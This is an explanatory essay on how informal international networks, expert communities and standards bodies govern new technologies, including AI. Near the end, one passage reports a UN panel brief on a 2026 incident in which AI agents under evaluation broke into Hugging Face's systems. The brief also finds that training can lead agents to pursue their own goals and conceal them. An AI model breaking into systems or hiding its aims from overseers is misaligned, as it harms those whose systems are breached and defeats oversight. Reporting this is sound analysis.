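# How informal international networks govern new technologies and become institutions

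## What informal governance networks are and why they often come first

Informal governance networks are groups of officials, experts or companies that meet regularly to coordinate policy across borders without a treaty. Many international rules for new and dangerous technologies began in such groups. In the Missile Technology Control Regime, one of the simpler cases, 35 member states follow a common policy on missile-related exports and keep a detailed list of the equipment, software and technology it covers. No treaty obliges them to do so. The members describe the regime on its website as "an informal political understanding among states" (quoted in Vabulas and Snidal 2020, *Cooperation under Autonomy*). Member governments apply the list through their own export-control laws, so a company that makes rocket motors in a member state still needs a licence to sell them abroad.

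### Who takes part

An informal network is founded without the ratified treaty that establishes a formal organisation. Its members instead agree on a communiqué, a memorandum or terms of reference, and sometimes put nothing in writing. Informal networks can still follow well-rehearsed routines, as G7 summits do, and informality is a poor guide to how closely members keep to what they agreed.

Informal bodies differ mainly in who attends. The members of an informal intergovernmental organisation are states. Vabulas and Snidal require it to have at least three states represented at a high level, shared expectations that the members have stated openly but not put into a treaty, and recurring meetings without a permanent secretariat. The G20, where the leaders and finance ministers of the largest economies meet, is one example. High-level attendance matters because the outcome doesn't legally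 bind the states, so their representatives need the authority to make political commitments.

In a transgovernmental network, regulators or agencies from several states deal with each other directly. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, says these officials build ties through frequent contact rather than formal negotiation, often with minimal supervision by foreign ministries. Bank supervisors on the Basel Committee work this way, and so do the government institutes that test advanced AI models.

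A hybrid network is an informal network in which public officials and private actors make rules together. Westerwinter, Abbott and Biersteker, in *Informal Governance in World Politics*, give the example of the Kimberley Process, in which governments, diamond companies and campaign groups run a certification scheme meant to keep rough diamonds from financing rebel armies. "Transnational" is a broader term for cross-border activity in which at least some participants are not governments. It covers both international hybrid networks and purely private ones, such as an industry association that writes its own code of conduct.

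### From loose norm to treaty organisation

States have many options between doing nothing and founding an international organisation. Vabulas and Snidal (2011) set these out as a range in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*. The main steps are below.

| Arrangement | What holds it together | What exists between meetings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit norm | An unspoken understanding | Nothing | Customary practice among states |
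| Explicit agreement | A spoken promise or a communiqué | Nothing | The 1985 Plaza communiqué on exchange rates |
| Conference | A shared wish to talk | A borrowed secretariat, for a limited time | The 1992 Earth Summit |
| Informal intergovernmental organisation | Shared expectations about what members will do | A rotating chair or borrowed staff | The G20 |
| Treaty organisation | A treaty | An independent secretariat | The World Trade Organization |
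| Autonomous organisation | A treaty that lets the body make and enforce rules | Central institutions with powers over members | The European Union |

The order is only rough, as Vabulas and Snidal concede, because formality has more than one dimension. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering has a secretariat but no treaty. Its terms of reference, cited in Roger's *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (2016), describe a "multilateral organization" whose authority "does not derive from an international treaty". The Eurogroup of euro-area finance ministers has had a treaty basis since 2009 but has no secretariat. In-between cases are common. Vabulas and Snidal's 2020 dataset includes 149 organisations, and they documented more than 200 close calls.

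### Hardening a rule and formalising a body

A rule and the body that wrote it can move along this range separately. Hardening means that a voluntary rule becomes legally required or that ignoring it starts to have serious consequences. Formalisation means that a network gains a lasting mandate, fixed procedures, staff or legal personality (the capacity to sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name).

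The missile regime's list became legally binding when governments applied it through national law, while the regime itself remained a political understanding. The Basel Committee's standards for bank capital took a similar path. A network can also become more formal without its rules gaining legal force. By 2017, 21 of the 149 organisations in the dataset had added a permanent secretariat without adopting a treaty, and a secretariat does not by itself make rules binding. So the legal force of a rule is poor evidence of its author's status, and companies may have to follow rules written by a network that never becomes an international organisation.

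Political scientists and lawyers usually measure how legal an arrangement is with a scheme that Kenneth Abbott and co-authors published in 2000. It has three parts:

- Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those it addresses.
- Precision is how exactly the rule states the conduct it requires.
- Delegation is how much authority the parties have handed to someone else, such as a court or secretariat, to interpret the rules, apply them or add to them.

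Obligation, precision and delegation can each be high or low independently of the others, which gives eight combinations. A treaty can be legally binding but too vague for any state to violate. The missile regime, by contrast, has a very precise list but places no legal obligation on its members and delegates almost nothing. Hardening mostly raises obligation and formalisation mostly raises delegation, while drafters can raise precision without either.

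Scoring real bodies is harder than the scheme suggests. In 2011 Vabulas and Snidal rated informal intergovernmental organisations low on obligation and precision, and low to moderate on delegation. In the published version, *Organization without delegation* (2013), they wrote that such bodies "may engender fairly high levels of obligation among members". The two judgements are consistent only if obligation includes political duty as well as legal duty. A government that breaks a public promise to its partners does damage its reputation and its position in later negotiations. But a measure of obligation that includes these effects no longer separates law from politics, so it seems better to reserve obligation for legal duty and treat the political consequences of ignoring a rule as part of hardening. The low rating for precision in both versions looks like a weak generalisation, because the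 missile regime specifies its list in detail.

### How fast informal bodies have multiplied

*Low-Cost Institutions* (Abbott and Faude, 2020) reports that "over the past three decades" informal intergovernmental organisations grew in number from 27 to 72, transgovernmental networks from 25 to 141, and transnational public-private partnerships (hybrid networks, in the terms above) from 26 to 167.

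These figures come from three separate counts. The intergovernmental figures are from Vabulas and Snidal's 2013 article, so they cannot cover most of the 2010s. The partnership figures are from a 2016 working paper by Oliver Westerwinter. The network figures are from a 2018 study by Abbott, Kauffmann and Lee for the OECD, *The contribution of trans-governmental networks of regulators to international regulatory co-operation*, which gathered information on 144 networks. However, Westerwinter and his co-editors cite the same page of that study for 15 networks before 1990 and 116 created since. The 116 equals the increase from 25 to 141, so the two accounts give the same increase but different starting numbers. The number of networks grew almost sixfold if it started at 25 and almost ninefold if it started at 15.

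Other counts use different definitions and reach different totals.

| Count | What it includes | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westerwinter and colleagues | Informal intergovernmental organisations | 1990–2014 | 28 to 82 |
| Westerwinter and colleagues | Public-private governance initiatives | 1990–2014 | 74 to 559 |
| Westerwinter and colleagues | Treaty organisations | 1990–2014 | 313, then growth of about 7% |
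| Roger | State-created bodies with a non-binding founding agreement, including some with small secretariats | 1975–2005 | 31 to 179 |

Vabulas and Snidal's 149 is again a different kind of count, covering all the informal intergovernmental organisations they could find since 1815, including defunct ones. Roger and Rowan (2021) worked with 260 in *Analyzing international organizations*.

Much of the variation in these counts comes from how researchers define informal organisations. Roger includes bodies with a small secretariat, whereas Vabulas and Snidal exclude them. Vabulas and Snidal listed the Basel Committee as an informal intergovernmental organisation in 2011, but Westerwinter and colleagues call it a transgovernmental network. The definition affects findings as well as totals. Vabulas and Snidal report that informal organisations are smaller than treaty organisations, with an average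 of 24 members compared with 37. Roger and Rowan (2022), in *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, find the two kinds similar in size.

Some of the recorded growth in informal bodies must come from better visibility, because such bodies leave thin records and a group from the 1950s is much harder to find than one with a website. None of these counts measures how much. Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge that their dataset probably leans towards established and well-documented groups, though they think the scarcity of nineteenth-century cases is mostly real. The evidence for a slowdown in formal agreements is stronger, because states register treaties. Abbott and Faude cite a count of some 35 multilateral treaties deposited with the United Nations in each decade from 1950 to 2000, 20 between 2000 and 2010, and none from 2011 to 2013. The shift towards informal bodies is therefore well supported,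 although its exact size is uncertain. The counts over time all end before governments began setting up bodies for advanced AI.

Informal networks are often the first international bodies to deal with a new problem, but most treaty organisations did not grow out of one. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 528 treaty organisations founded between 1815 and 2015, whereas only 11 of the 149 bodies in the 2020 dataset had acquired both a treaty and a secretariat by 2017. Even if the dataset misses several informal ancestors for each one it records, that would still hold. Frequently nothing more formal follows an informal network, and 94 of the 149 were still purely informal in 2017.

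### Informality as the cheap option

One explanation for this is that informal institutions are easier to set up and change than treaties. *Choosing low-cost institutions in global governance*, by Abbott and Faude, groups informal intergovernmental organisations, transgovernmental networks and public-private partnerships together as "low-cost institutions". Governments can create them without ratification, run them with few procedures, and alter or leave them without legal consequences. Governments also give up less control over their own policy. Meanwhile, treaties have become harder to negotiate, because there are more states, and a larger and more varied group takes longer to agree. The figures Westerwinter and colleagues use show 75 states in 1950 and 195 in 2014.

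Informal groups are easy to set up and change, which matters most when nobody yet understands the problem. A treaty fixes a design when it is signed and usually needs broad consent to amend. With a new technology, negotiators may not yet know which uses are dangerous, which safeguards work or which companies will matter in five years. An informal group can adopt a provisional rule, see what happens and revise it, and it can also change its own membership. For example, states set up the Financial Stability Forum in 1999 as an informal group to discuss financial risks. After the 2008 crisis, the G20 states restructured it within about a year as the Financial Stability Board.

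Informal arrangements also have drawbacks. In 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which states cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, instead of seeking to amend the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Abbott and Faude point out that this informal route gave participants no new authority to intercept such shipments on the high seas. They consider low-cost institutions a poor choice where members disagree sharply over who gains, where members are likely to break their promises and where violations would be hard to detect. Informal institutions lack some of the means that treaty organisations have to monitor members and enforce commitments.

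That concession makes it hard to apply the cost explanation to new technologies, which are often both uncertain and tempting to cheat on. Uncertainty favours an informal body, while the temptation to cheat favours a treaty. Security is the obvious area to check, and states disproportionately choose informal bodies there: 32% of the informal organisations in Vabulas and Snidal's dataset deal mainly with security, against 4% of treaty organisations. They attribute this to secrecy and to how highly states value autonomy in security matters. That is plausible, but it also means that proponents of the cost explanation can now cite some advantage of informality for almost any outcome.

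The theory's predictions about disagreement have the same weakness. Roger, summarising earlier work in this tradition, lists differing interests among states as a reason to expect a formal body, since a strong secretariat can keep the parties honest. Westerwinter and colleagues expect an informal body when preferences differ, because a treaty would take too long to agree. Both arguments are plausible, but a theory that contains both needs a way to predict which will dominate.

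### Informality as the choice of powerful states and their agencies

Roger's alternative starts with which part of each government negotiates over a cross-border problem. If it is an independent agency, such as a securities regulator, the officials there will tend to want an informal body, because a treaty would bring in legislators, diplomats and budget committees, and the agency would lose some control over its own work. Elected politicians and the departments under them tend to prefer treaties, which are prestigious to sign and harder for the next government to undo. They settle for an informal body when opponents at home could block ratification.

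Then the states bargain. If they all want the same form, they get it. Bank supervision went this way, since central banks and regulators dominated every important delegation. If they disagree, the outcome should match the preference of whichever state can best live without a deal or make the lack of one painful for others. Roger's example is the trade system after 1945. Opposition in the United States stopped the planned International Trade Organization, American officials built up the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade instead, and the Europeans went along. (The example is an awkward one for a theory about non-binding foundations, because the Agreement's trade commitments were binding. What it lacked was an organisation.)

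Roger tested this on 90 organisations that 25 OECD states created between 1950 and 2005. For each one, Roger worked from lists of the people who negotiated it. A delegate from an independent body scored +1 and any other delegate −1. If $s_i$ is the average score for state $i$'s delegation, the organisation's overall score is

$$A = \sum_i s_i \cdot \frac{GDP_i}{\sum_j GDP_j}$$

so that delegations from larger economies count for more. Take an invented case with two states, one with three times the GDP of the other. The larger sends three regulators and one diplomat, for an average of 0.5. The smaller sends only diplomats, for an average of −1. The overall score is 0.5 × 0.75 − 1 × 0.25, or 0.125, which means that independent agencies had slightly the upper hand. Roger found that the features of the problem explained the form of an organisation to some extent, and that agency autonomy and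 domestic constraints in powerful states had a strong influence as well.

This is the most direct test of the two explanations, but it has limits. Ninety organisations is a small sample for separating several overlapping causes. It covers only rich democracies, so it offers little evidence about bodies in which China is a central member. Governments also send technical regulators to deal with technical problems rather than picking negotiators at random, and those problems may be the ones that suit an informal body. Roger tried to correct for this, but no correction can be complete with historical data.

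Other findings offer some support for each side. Westerwinter and Bernhard Reinsberg found that, in international development, states were more likely to choose public-private initiatives when the cooperating group was small, its members' preferences differed, and its members were economically powerful. They treat the explanations as complementary. Membership figures also fit the power account. Each of the G8 states belongs to between 47 and 59 informal intergovernmental organisations, while most smaller and poorer states belong to 10 to 20, though rich states can also afford to attend more meetings. Carlson and Koremenos found that absolute monarchies cooperate with each other informally more than democracies do, apparently because they value the secrecy. This complicates the domestic explanation, since absolute monarchies have no legislature to get around.

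### What would tell the two explanations apart

For a new technology, both accounts usually predict that states will start with an informal body, because the problem is uncertain, technical agencies understand it best, and a treaty would face resistance at home. Their choice of an informal body is therefore not evidence that the form suits the problem.

Cases where the problem is the same but the negotiators differ are more informative. If states match the form to the problem, bodies that do the same job in different regions should be about equally formal. Roger reports that in money laundering, banking and metrology (the science of measurement) they often are not, which counts against the cost account in its simple form. Competition policy offers a comparison over time. Antitrust agencies in the United States and Europe had long cooperated informally, but when trade officials and foreign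 ministries became involved, from the 1980s, they pushed the subject towards the World Trade Organization. Developing countries eventually blocked the move. The comparison is imperfect because competition policy had also become more of a trade issue by the time these officials became involved.

The accounts also predict different things as a field matures. If networks stay informal mainly because of uncertainty, they should formalise once their members understand the problem. If the reason is the autonomy of agencies or the preference of a powerful state, better understanding should change little, and formalisation should follow a change of government, a scandal that brings in politicians or a shift in bargaining power. The 94 organisations that were still purely informal in 2017 had an average age of 19 years, and one of them, the Zangger Committee of nuclear exporters, was nearly fifty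 years old by 2020. Uncertainty about a problem seems unlikely to last that long, though a cost theorist can reply that flexibility and secrecy remain useful after the uncertainty has gone.

The best evidence would be how well these bodies perform. If states chose them because they suited the task, they should on average work about as well as treaty organisations would have, whereas if officials chose them to protect their autonomy, there should be more mismatches between form and task, such as the Proliferation Security Initiative's lack of authority at sea. Testing this would require a measure of success that applies to fields as different as banking and missile exports, but the existing datasets record founding dates, members and legal form instead.

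## How expert groups turn shared judgement into policy

The cost and power explanations both assume that governments know roughly what they want from cooperation. With a new technology they often don't, because nobody in the ministry can say what it will do or which safeguards would work. Officials then have to rely on outside judgement, and experts who already agree on what the problem is are well placed to provide it.

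Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, gave the standard definition. The members are professionals with recognised expertise, from one discipline or several, who share:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging evidence
- a common policy project, which they presumably believe will improve human welfare

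Most expert groups are not epistemic communities. Economists as a whole share methods but not policy aims, so Haas treats them as a profession, though Keynesian economists could form an epistemic community within it. Members of a lobby share aims, but they would keep lobbying even if evidence contradicted their beliefs, whereas members of an epistemic community should withdraw from the debate. This test is hard to apply because evidence rarely contradicts a group's beliefs so clearly that everyone can see who withdrew.

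### From uncertainty to policy

In Haas's account, governments turn to experts when they are uncertain how something works. A government needs a scientist to find out whether a chemical destroys the ozone layer, whereas it would ask its diplomats or spies about another state's intentions. A crisis often prompts the search for advice because it discredits the usual procedures. Experts can also prompt it by publishing an alarming finding.

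The experts then explain what causes the problem, the likely effects of each option and sometimes who would gain or lose. Ministers still choose the policy, but from a list that the experts have already shortened.

Next, members of the group take posts in ministries, national delegations and international secretariats. Haas stresses this step because an idea needs someone with bureaucratic power to advance it. Many posts opened between 1972 and 1982, when 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources.

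Finally, governments turn the experts' shared diagnosis into policy. Officials in one country influence their counterparts elsewhere, and national positions converge. The resulting institutions can keep cooperation going after the balance of power that first supported it has changed.

Agreement among experts does not guarantee cooperation. Experts on international commodity agreements came to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and efforts to coordinate policy collapsed. Haas accepts that politics tends to settle the matter when experts disagree.

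### Pollution in the Mediterranean

Haas had earlier studied Mediterranean pollution in *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989) and the book *Saving the Mediterranean* (1990). In 1975, 16 coastal states, several of them hostile to one another, adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan under the United Nations Environment Programme. Algeria's government had suspected that pollution control was a way for rich countries to hold back poorer ones.

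Mediterranean governments at first worried mainly about oil from ships. Ecologists, including some on the staff of the UN Environment Programme, argued that rivers, sewage and factories were also important sources of pollution. The programme gave laboratories around the sea equipment and training, so scientists from poorer countries had their own data and more standing at home. The states signed a framework convention in 1976 and a protocol on pollution from land in 1980.

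Haas found that where members of this ecological community had gained official posts, as in Algeria and Egypt, governments supported the plan more strongly and adopted broader pollution controls at home. Algeria is the strongest evidence that the experts influenced policy, because its government had opposed the plan before its own experts gained influence. Elsewhere, governments may have hired ecologists because they already meant to act on pollution.

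The study covers what governments agreed to do, not whether the sea got cleaner. In *Contributions to International Environmental Negotiation in the Mediterranean Context*, Kütting criticises research on international environmental agreements for putting the level of cooperation ahead of how well it deals with the problem. In *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, Frantzi and Lovett distinguish the theory's account of how the plan emerged from the question of whether science also drove its operation afterwards.

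It is also unclear how typical the Mediterranean case is. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most research on epistemic communities had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. *Still Saving the Mediterranean* (Balsiger, Cugusi and VanDeveer) reports that scholars now apply the concept from the local to the global scale and to subjects well beyond the environment. But a collection of single cases can't show how often experts fail, especially if researchers tend to pick cases where experts mattered.

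### Asilomar and the rules for recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a modified microbe might spread disease. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to consider writing guidelines.

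About 140 people met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. Most were molecular biologists from the United States and about a dozen other countries. A few lawyers and a group of journalists also attended. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. This left laboratory safety, on which the participants could plausibly claim authority.

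The participants agreed that most of the research should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice at the bench to sealed laboratories. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The participants advised against a few experiments for the time being, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Most participants supported these conclusions, but James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates, objected.

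The NIH had already set up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA, which first met as soon as Asilomar ended. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that turned the Asilomar principles into detailed containment levels. Researchers with NIH grants had to follow them or risk losing their funding. Later versions covered all recombinant DNA work at any institution that received NIH money for such work, whoever paid for the particular experiment. Congress considered several bills to regulate the field but passed none, so the guidelines remained voluntary for companies working with their own money.

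The rules became policy in about 16 months without legislation. Haas describes a slow step in which experts work their way into government, but this was hardly necessary here because biomedical scientists already ran the agency that funded the research. The participants also had an interest in the outcome, because they wanted to get back to work and their own rules could head off stricter ones from Congress. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines within a few years, as experience suggested that the early fears had been excessive.

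### Heritable genome editing

Expert statements did much less to control the editing of human embryos, which passes genetic changes on to later generations. In December 2015, after the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made such editing feasible, the American, British and Chinese science academies held an international summit. Its organisers declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate.

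In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The news broke on the eve of the second summit, in Hong Kong. Scientists condemned the work almost unanimously, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

Funding explains part of the difference from Asilomar, after which the NIH could attach conditions to the grants that American molecular biologists depended on. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, so the NIH has few grants to withhold in this field, even in the United States. The academies behind the 2015 summit had no power over a scientist in Shenzhen. There were also far more people to watch. In 1975 only a small number of groups could do recombinant DNA work, and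 many of them knew each other. By 2018 thousands of laboratories used CRISPR, and the materials were cheap.

The experts also agreed less. In 2017 a committee of the US academies concluded that clinical trials might be acceptable in future under strict conditions. Most experts thought 2018 was too early for such trials, but they disagreed about whether anyone should ever run them. Their rule was also imprecise, because it required broad agreement in society, which nobody can check the way an inspector checks a laboratory's containment level.

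Two cases can't show which of these factors mattered most, but funding probably mattered more than unanimity, since Asilomar wasn't unanimous either. The comparison is also a little unfair to the genome editors. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and the system survived. With embryo editing, a single breach can mean a birth, so even very high compliance would count as failure. China did turn the experts' norm into law, making it a crime to implant edited embryos from 2021, but only after someone had broken the norm.

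Advanced AI partly resembles both cases. Few companies can train the most capable models, but they do so with private money, and experts disagree about the largest risks.

### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the participating governments backed a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Britain's AI safety institute supplied the secretariat. About 30 countries, together with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominated people to an advisory group. The group commented on drafts, but the writers controlled the text.

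An interim edition with 75 contributing experts came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, with 96, followed in January 2025. Two short updates came out that autumn, and a second full edition, with more than 100 experts, appeared in February 2026. The writers' mandate is to summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work. They make no policy recommendations, so in Haas's terms they supply only a diagnosis.

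The 2025 edition records that experts disagree widely even about whether humans might lose control of AI systems, with some calling this implausible and others likely. By Haas's definition, the contributors look more like a profession than an epistemic community, because they share standards of evidence but not beliefs about the most contested risk. That makes the report more credible to readers who disagree with each other, but less likely to push any government in a particular direction.

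### Unofficial dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

A smaller group of senior Chinese and Western scientists has gone further. They began meeting in October 2023 as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, without representing their governments. Participants include Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, another Turing Award winner. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines for AI development, writing that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, they called for international work on verifying that developers respect such limits.

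These participants share causal beliefs and a policy project, so they fit Haas's definition better than the contributors to the official report do, but they are further from power. The nearest precedent is nuclear arms control, which Emanuel Adler studied for the same 1992 journal issue. American strategists worked out ideas about limiting missile defences, Soviet experts took them up, and in 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. This process took more than a decade and needed people with access to leaders on both sides. The AI dialogues have produced agreed statements and regular contact between scientists who might otherwise not meet, but there is little public evidence that they have changed a government's position.

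### The UN scientific panel

The United Nations now has a more formal body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established it by consensus in August 2025, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel. It must produce an annual report for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all countries, and may also issue shorter briefs. In March 2026 its members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

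| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Political support from governments at a summit | General Assembly resolution |
| Members | About 100 contributors for each full edition, plus government nominees who advise | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, at most two of any nationality |
| Subject | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and safeguards | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
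| Secretariat | Britain's AI safety institute | The UN's digital office, with staff from its telecommunications and education and science agencies |
| Output by late 2026 | An interim edition, two full editions and two updates | A preliminary report and a thematic brief |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, from the economy to child safety. It mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio as adding that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

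The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed with its thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September. It examines an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concludes that the immediate lesson concerns basic cybersecurity failures, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing.

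The UN panel took several things from the informal report, most obviously Bengio. It also took the format, a synthesis of existing research that avoids prescribing policy and comes out shortly before an intergovernmental meeting. At least one argument seems to have carried over too. The 2025 edition of the safety report described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. The panel's preliminary report makes nearly the same point to all UN member states.

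The United Nations traces the panel to an advisory body that the Secretary-General convened in 2023 and to the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024. The safety report continued as a separate project, and its second full edition appeared in the same month that the Assembly appointed the panel. The panel has neither the report's advisory group of government nominees nor its narrower focus on general-purpose AI.

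American support did not carry over from the safety report to the panel either. The United States had nominated an adviser for the 2025 report. But the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, and Desmarais (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. Two of the proposed experts were from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, but that doesn't oblige the US government to listen to them.

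The panel has a lasting mandate, fixed terms and a secretariat, so expert advice on AI has become more formal, but this has not made any rule more binding. The panel cannot set or enforce standards, and unlike the NIH, it has no grants to withhold.

### Governments choose which experts to hear

The weak point in Haas's theory is that governments can usually find an expert who agrees with them, because many groups offer advice on any new problem. A researcher who works backwards from the policy a government adopted will nearly always find experts who recommended it, and they will look influential even if the government had already made up its mind.

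The UN panel faced this problem from the start. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the bargaining in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and some guidance over the panel's administration. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. More than 2,600 people applied under the final procedure. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed them. After considering nominations from member states, he proposed 40 names, and the Assembly approved the list.

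Governments have less control over what the AI panel writes than over who sits on it. They approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's main climate science body, whose assessments take six or seven years. The AI panel does not need their approval for its findings, which helps to explain how it could publish a brief on the Hugging Face breach within months. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, such briefs also receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

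Technology companies and donors could also put pressure on the panel. Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main job is at a large US technology company. In September 2026, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. Members must disclose such interests, but disclosure doesn't remove them.

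The choice of experts matters partly because it affects how they define the problem. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI plays down the people who design and train the systems, and that policies that draw on it will do the same. The September brief criticizes training methods, which suggests that the definition has not stopped the panel from looking at what developers do. Still, whoever defines a problem does narrow the choice of remedies, and Salvaggio's argument and Haas's both rely on this mechanism.

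Haas grants that politicians sometimes consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. But he argues that these experts "may succeed in imposing their views", which can move policy towards goals the politicians never had in mind. He also argues that a government facing real uncertainty often doesn't know which advice would serve its interests, so it can't just pick the convenient expert. And once it has handed a task to specialists, the arrangement may outlast the crisis that prompted it.

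This reply is reasonable, but only evidence from particular cases can support it. Haas proposes comparing a government's beliefs before and after the experts became active, and comparing countries that had such experts with countries that didn't. Algeria's change of position on Mediterranean pollution passes the first part of this test. Haas also cites atmospheric scientists at a company who stuck to their findings on the ozone layer even though this went against the company's immediate economic interests. In the same journal issue, however, John Ikenberry examined the economic settlement after the Second World War and found that experts could agree only in areas away from the main political fights. Haas accepts that the distribution of power between states still limits what any expert group can achieve.

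AI is now close to the centre of those fights, which makes it a hard case for the theory. Evidence for the theory would have to show a government reversing a stated position after expert advice, somewhat against its own interests. The UN panel is too new to have produced an example. The terms of its first 40 experts all end on 11 February 2029, and governments can then choose again, knowing what those experts wrote.

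## How technical standards acquire legal force

Technical standards are documents that set out an agreed way to make, test or manage something. They give companies much of the detail they need to build and test products that use a new technology. Private bodies write most standards, and at first nobody has to follow them. Some become hard to avoid because every trading partner uses them, and others because a law refers to them.

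### How a committee writes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations in Geneva. Each has one member per country, usually the national standards body, which may be a private association or a government agency. They share a committee on information technology, which set up a subcommittee on AI in 2017. Countries that want to work on a subject join its committee as participating members, and others can observe.

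A standard normally goes through these stages:

1. A national body or a committee proposes a subject. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must agree, and four or five of them must promise to send experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes a draft. They are supposed to contribute as individuals rather than speak for a country or an employer.
3. The committee sends the draft to its members for comment and revises it until no important group still firmly opposes it.
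4. In the enquiry, all national members have twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. If the text still needs technical changes, members vote again on a final draft, with the same thresholds.
6. ISO or IEC publishes the standard, usually for a fee, and reviews it at least every five years.

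This often takes about three years. Another organisation can shorten it by bringing a finished document straight to the enquiry. Microsoft used this route for its Word and Excel file format, through the industry association Ecma. The draft failed in September 2007 because only 53% of the participating members' votes were in favour and 26% of all votes were against. It passed in 2008 after changes to the text, with 75% in favour and 14% against. ISO and IEC already had a standard for such files, the OpenDocument format, which several of Microsoft's competitors had backed, so the approval left the market with two standards for the same job.

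### Rough consensus and running code

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's core protocols, has no national members and takes no formal votes. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and comment on a draft. In 1992 David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, summed up the method as "rough consensus and running code".

The chairs of an IETF working group decide whether it has reached rough consensus, and sometimes ask participants in a room to hum for or against an option. Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) explains that chairs should check whether the group has answered each objection, however many people hold it. One engineer who finds a real flaw can therefore stop a popular draft. A steering group then reviews the text, and anyone can read the published version for free. To reach the highest status, Internet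 Standard, a protocol needs wide use and at least two independent implementations that work together.

The two methods competed directly in the 1980s. Many governments backed Open Systems Interconnection, a family of network protocols that ISO was developing. From August 1990 the US government required federal agencies to buy networks that supported it. But the internet's own protocols, TCP/IP, already worked and had users, and the government dropped its requirement in 1995.

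Running code is a good test of whether two computers can exchange data, but a much weaker test of whether a technology's effects are acceptable. Two programs that screen job applicants can exchange data without error while both unfairly reject disabled applicants. Much of AI regulation concerns whether such effects are acceptable, which helps explain why it relies more on committees.

### Why one standard tends to win

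A standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A recent example is the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. It gives AI applications a common way to use outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. Without a shared protocol, connecting 10 applications to 200 tools can take up to 2,000 separate connectors, one for each pair. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one interface, for a total of 210.

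Two of Anthropic's competitors announced support for its Model Context Protocol in 2025, OpenAI in March and Google DeepMind in April. Every tool that supported the protocol gave developers another reason to use it, and a rival protocol would have started with almost no tools. No national body voted on its adoption. The protocol was already common by December 2025, when Anthropic handed it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects.

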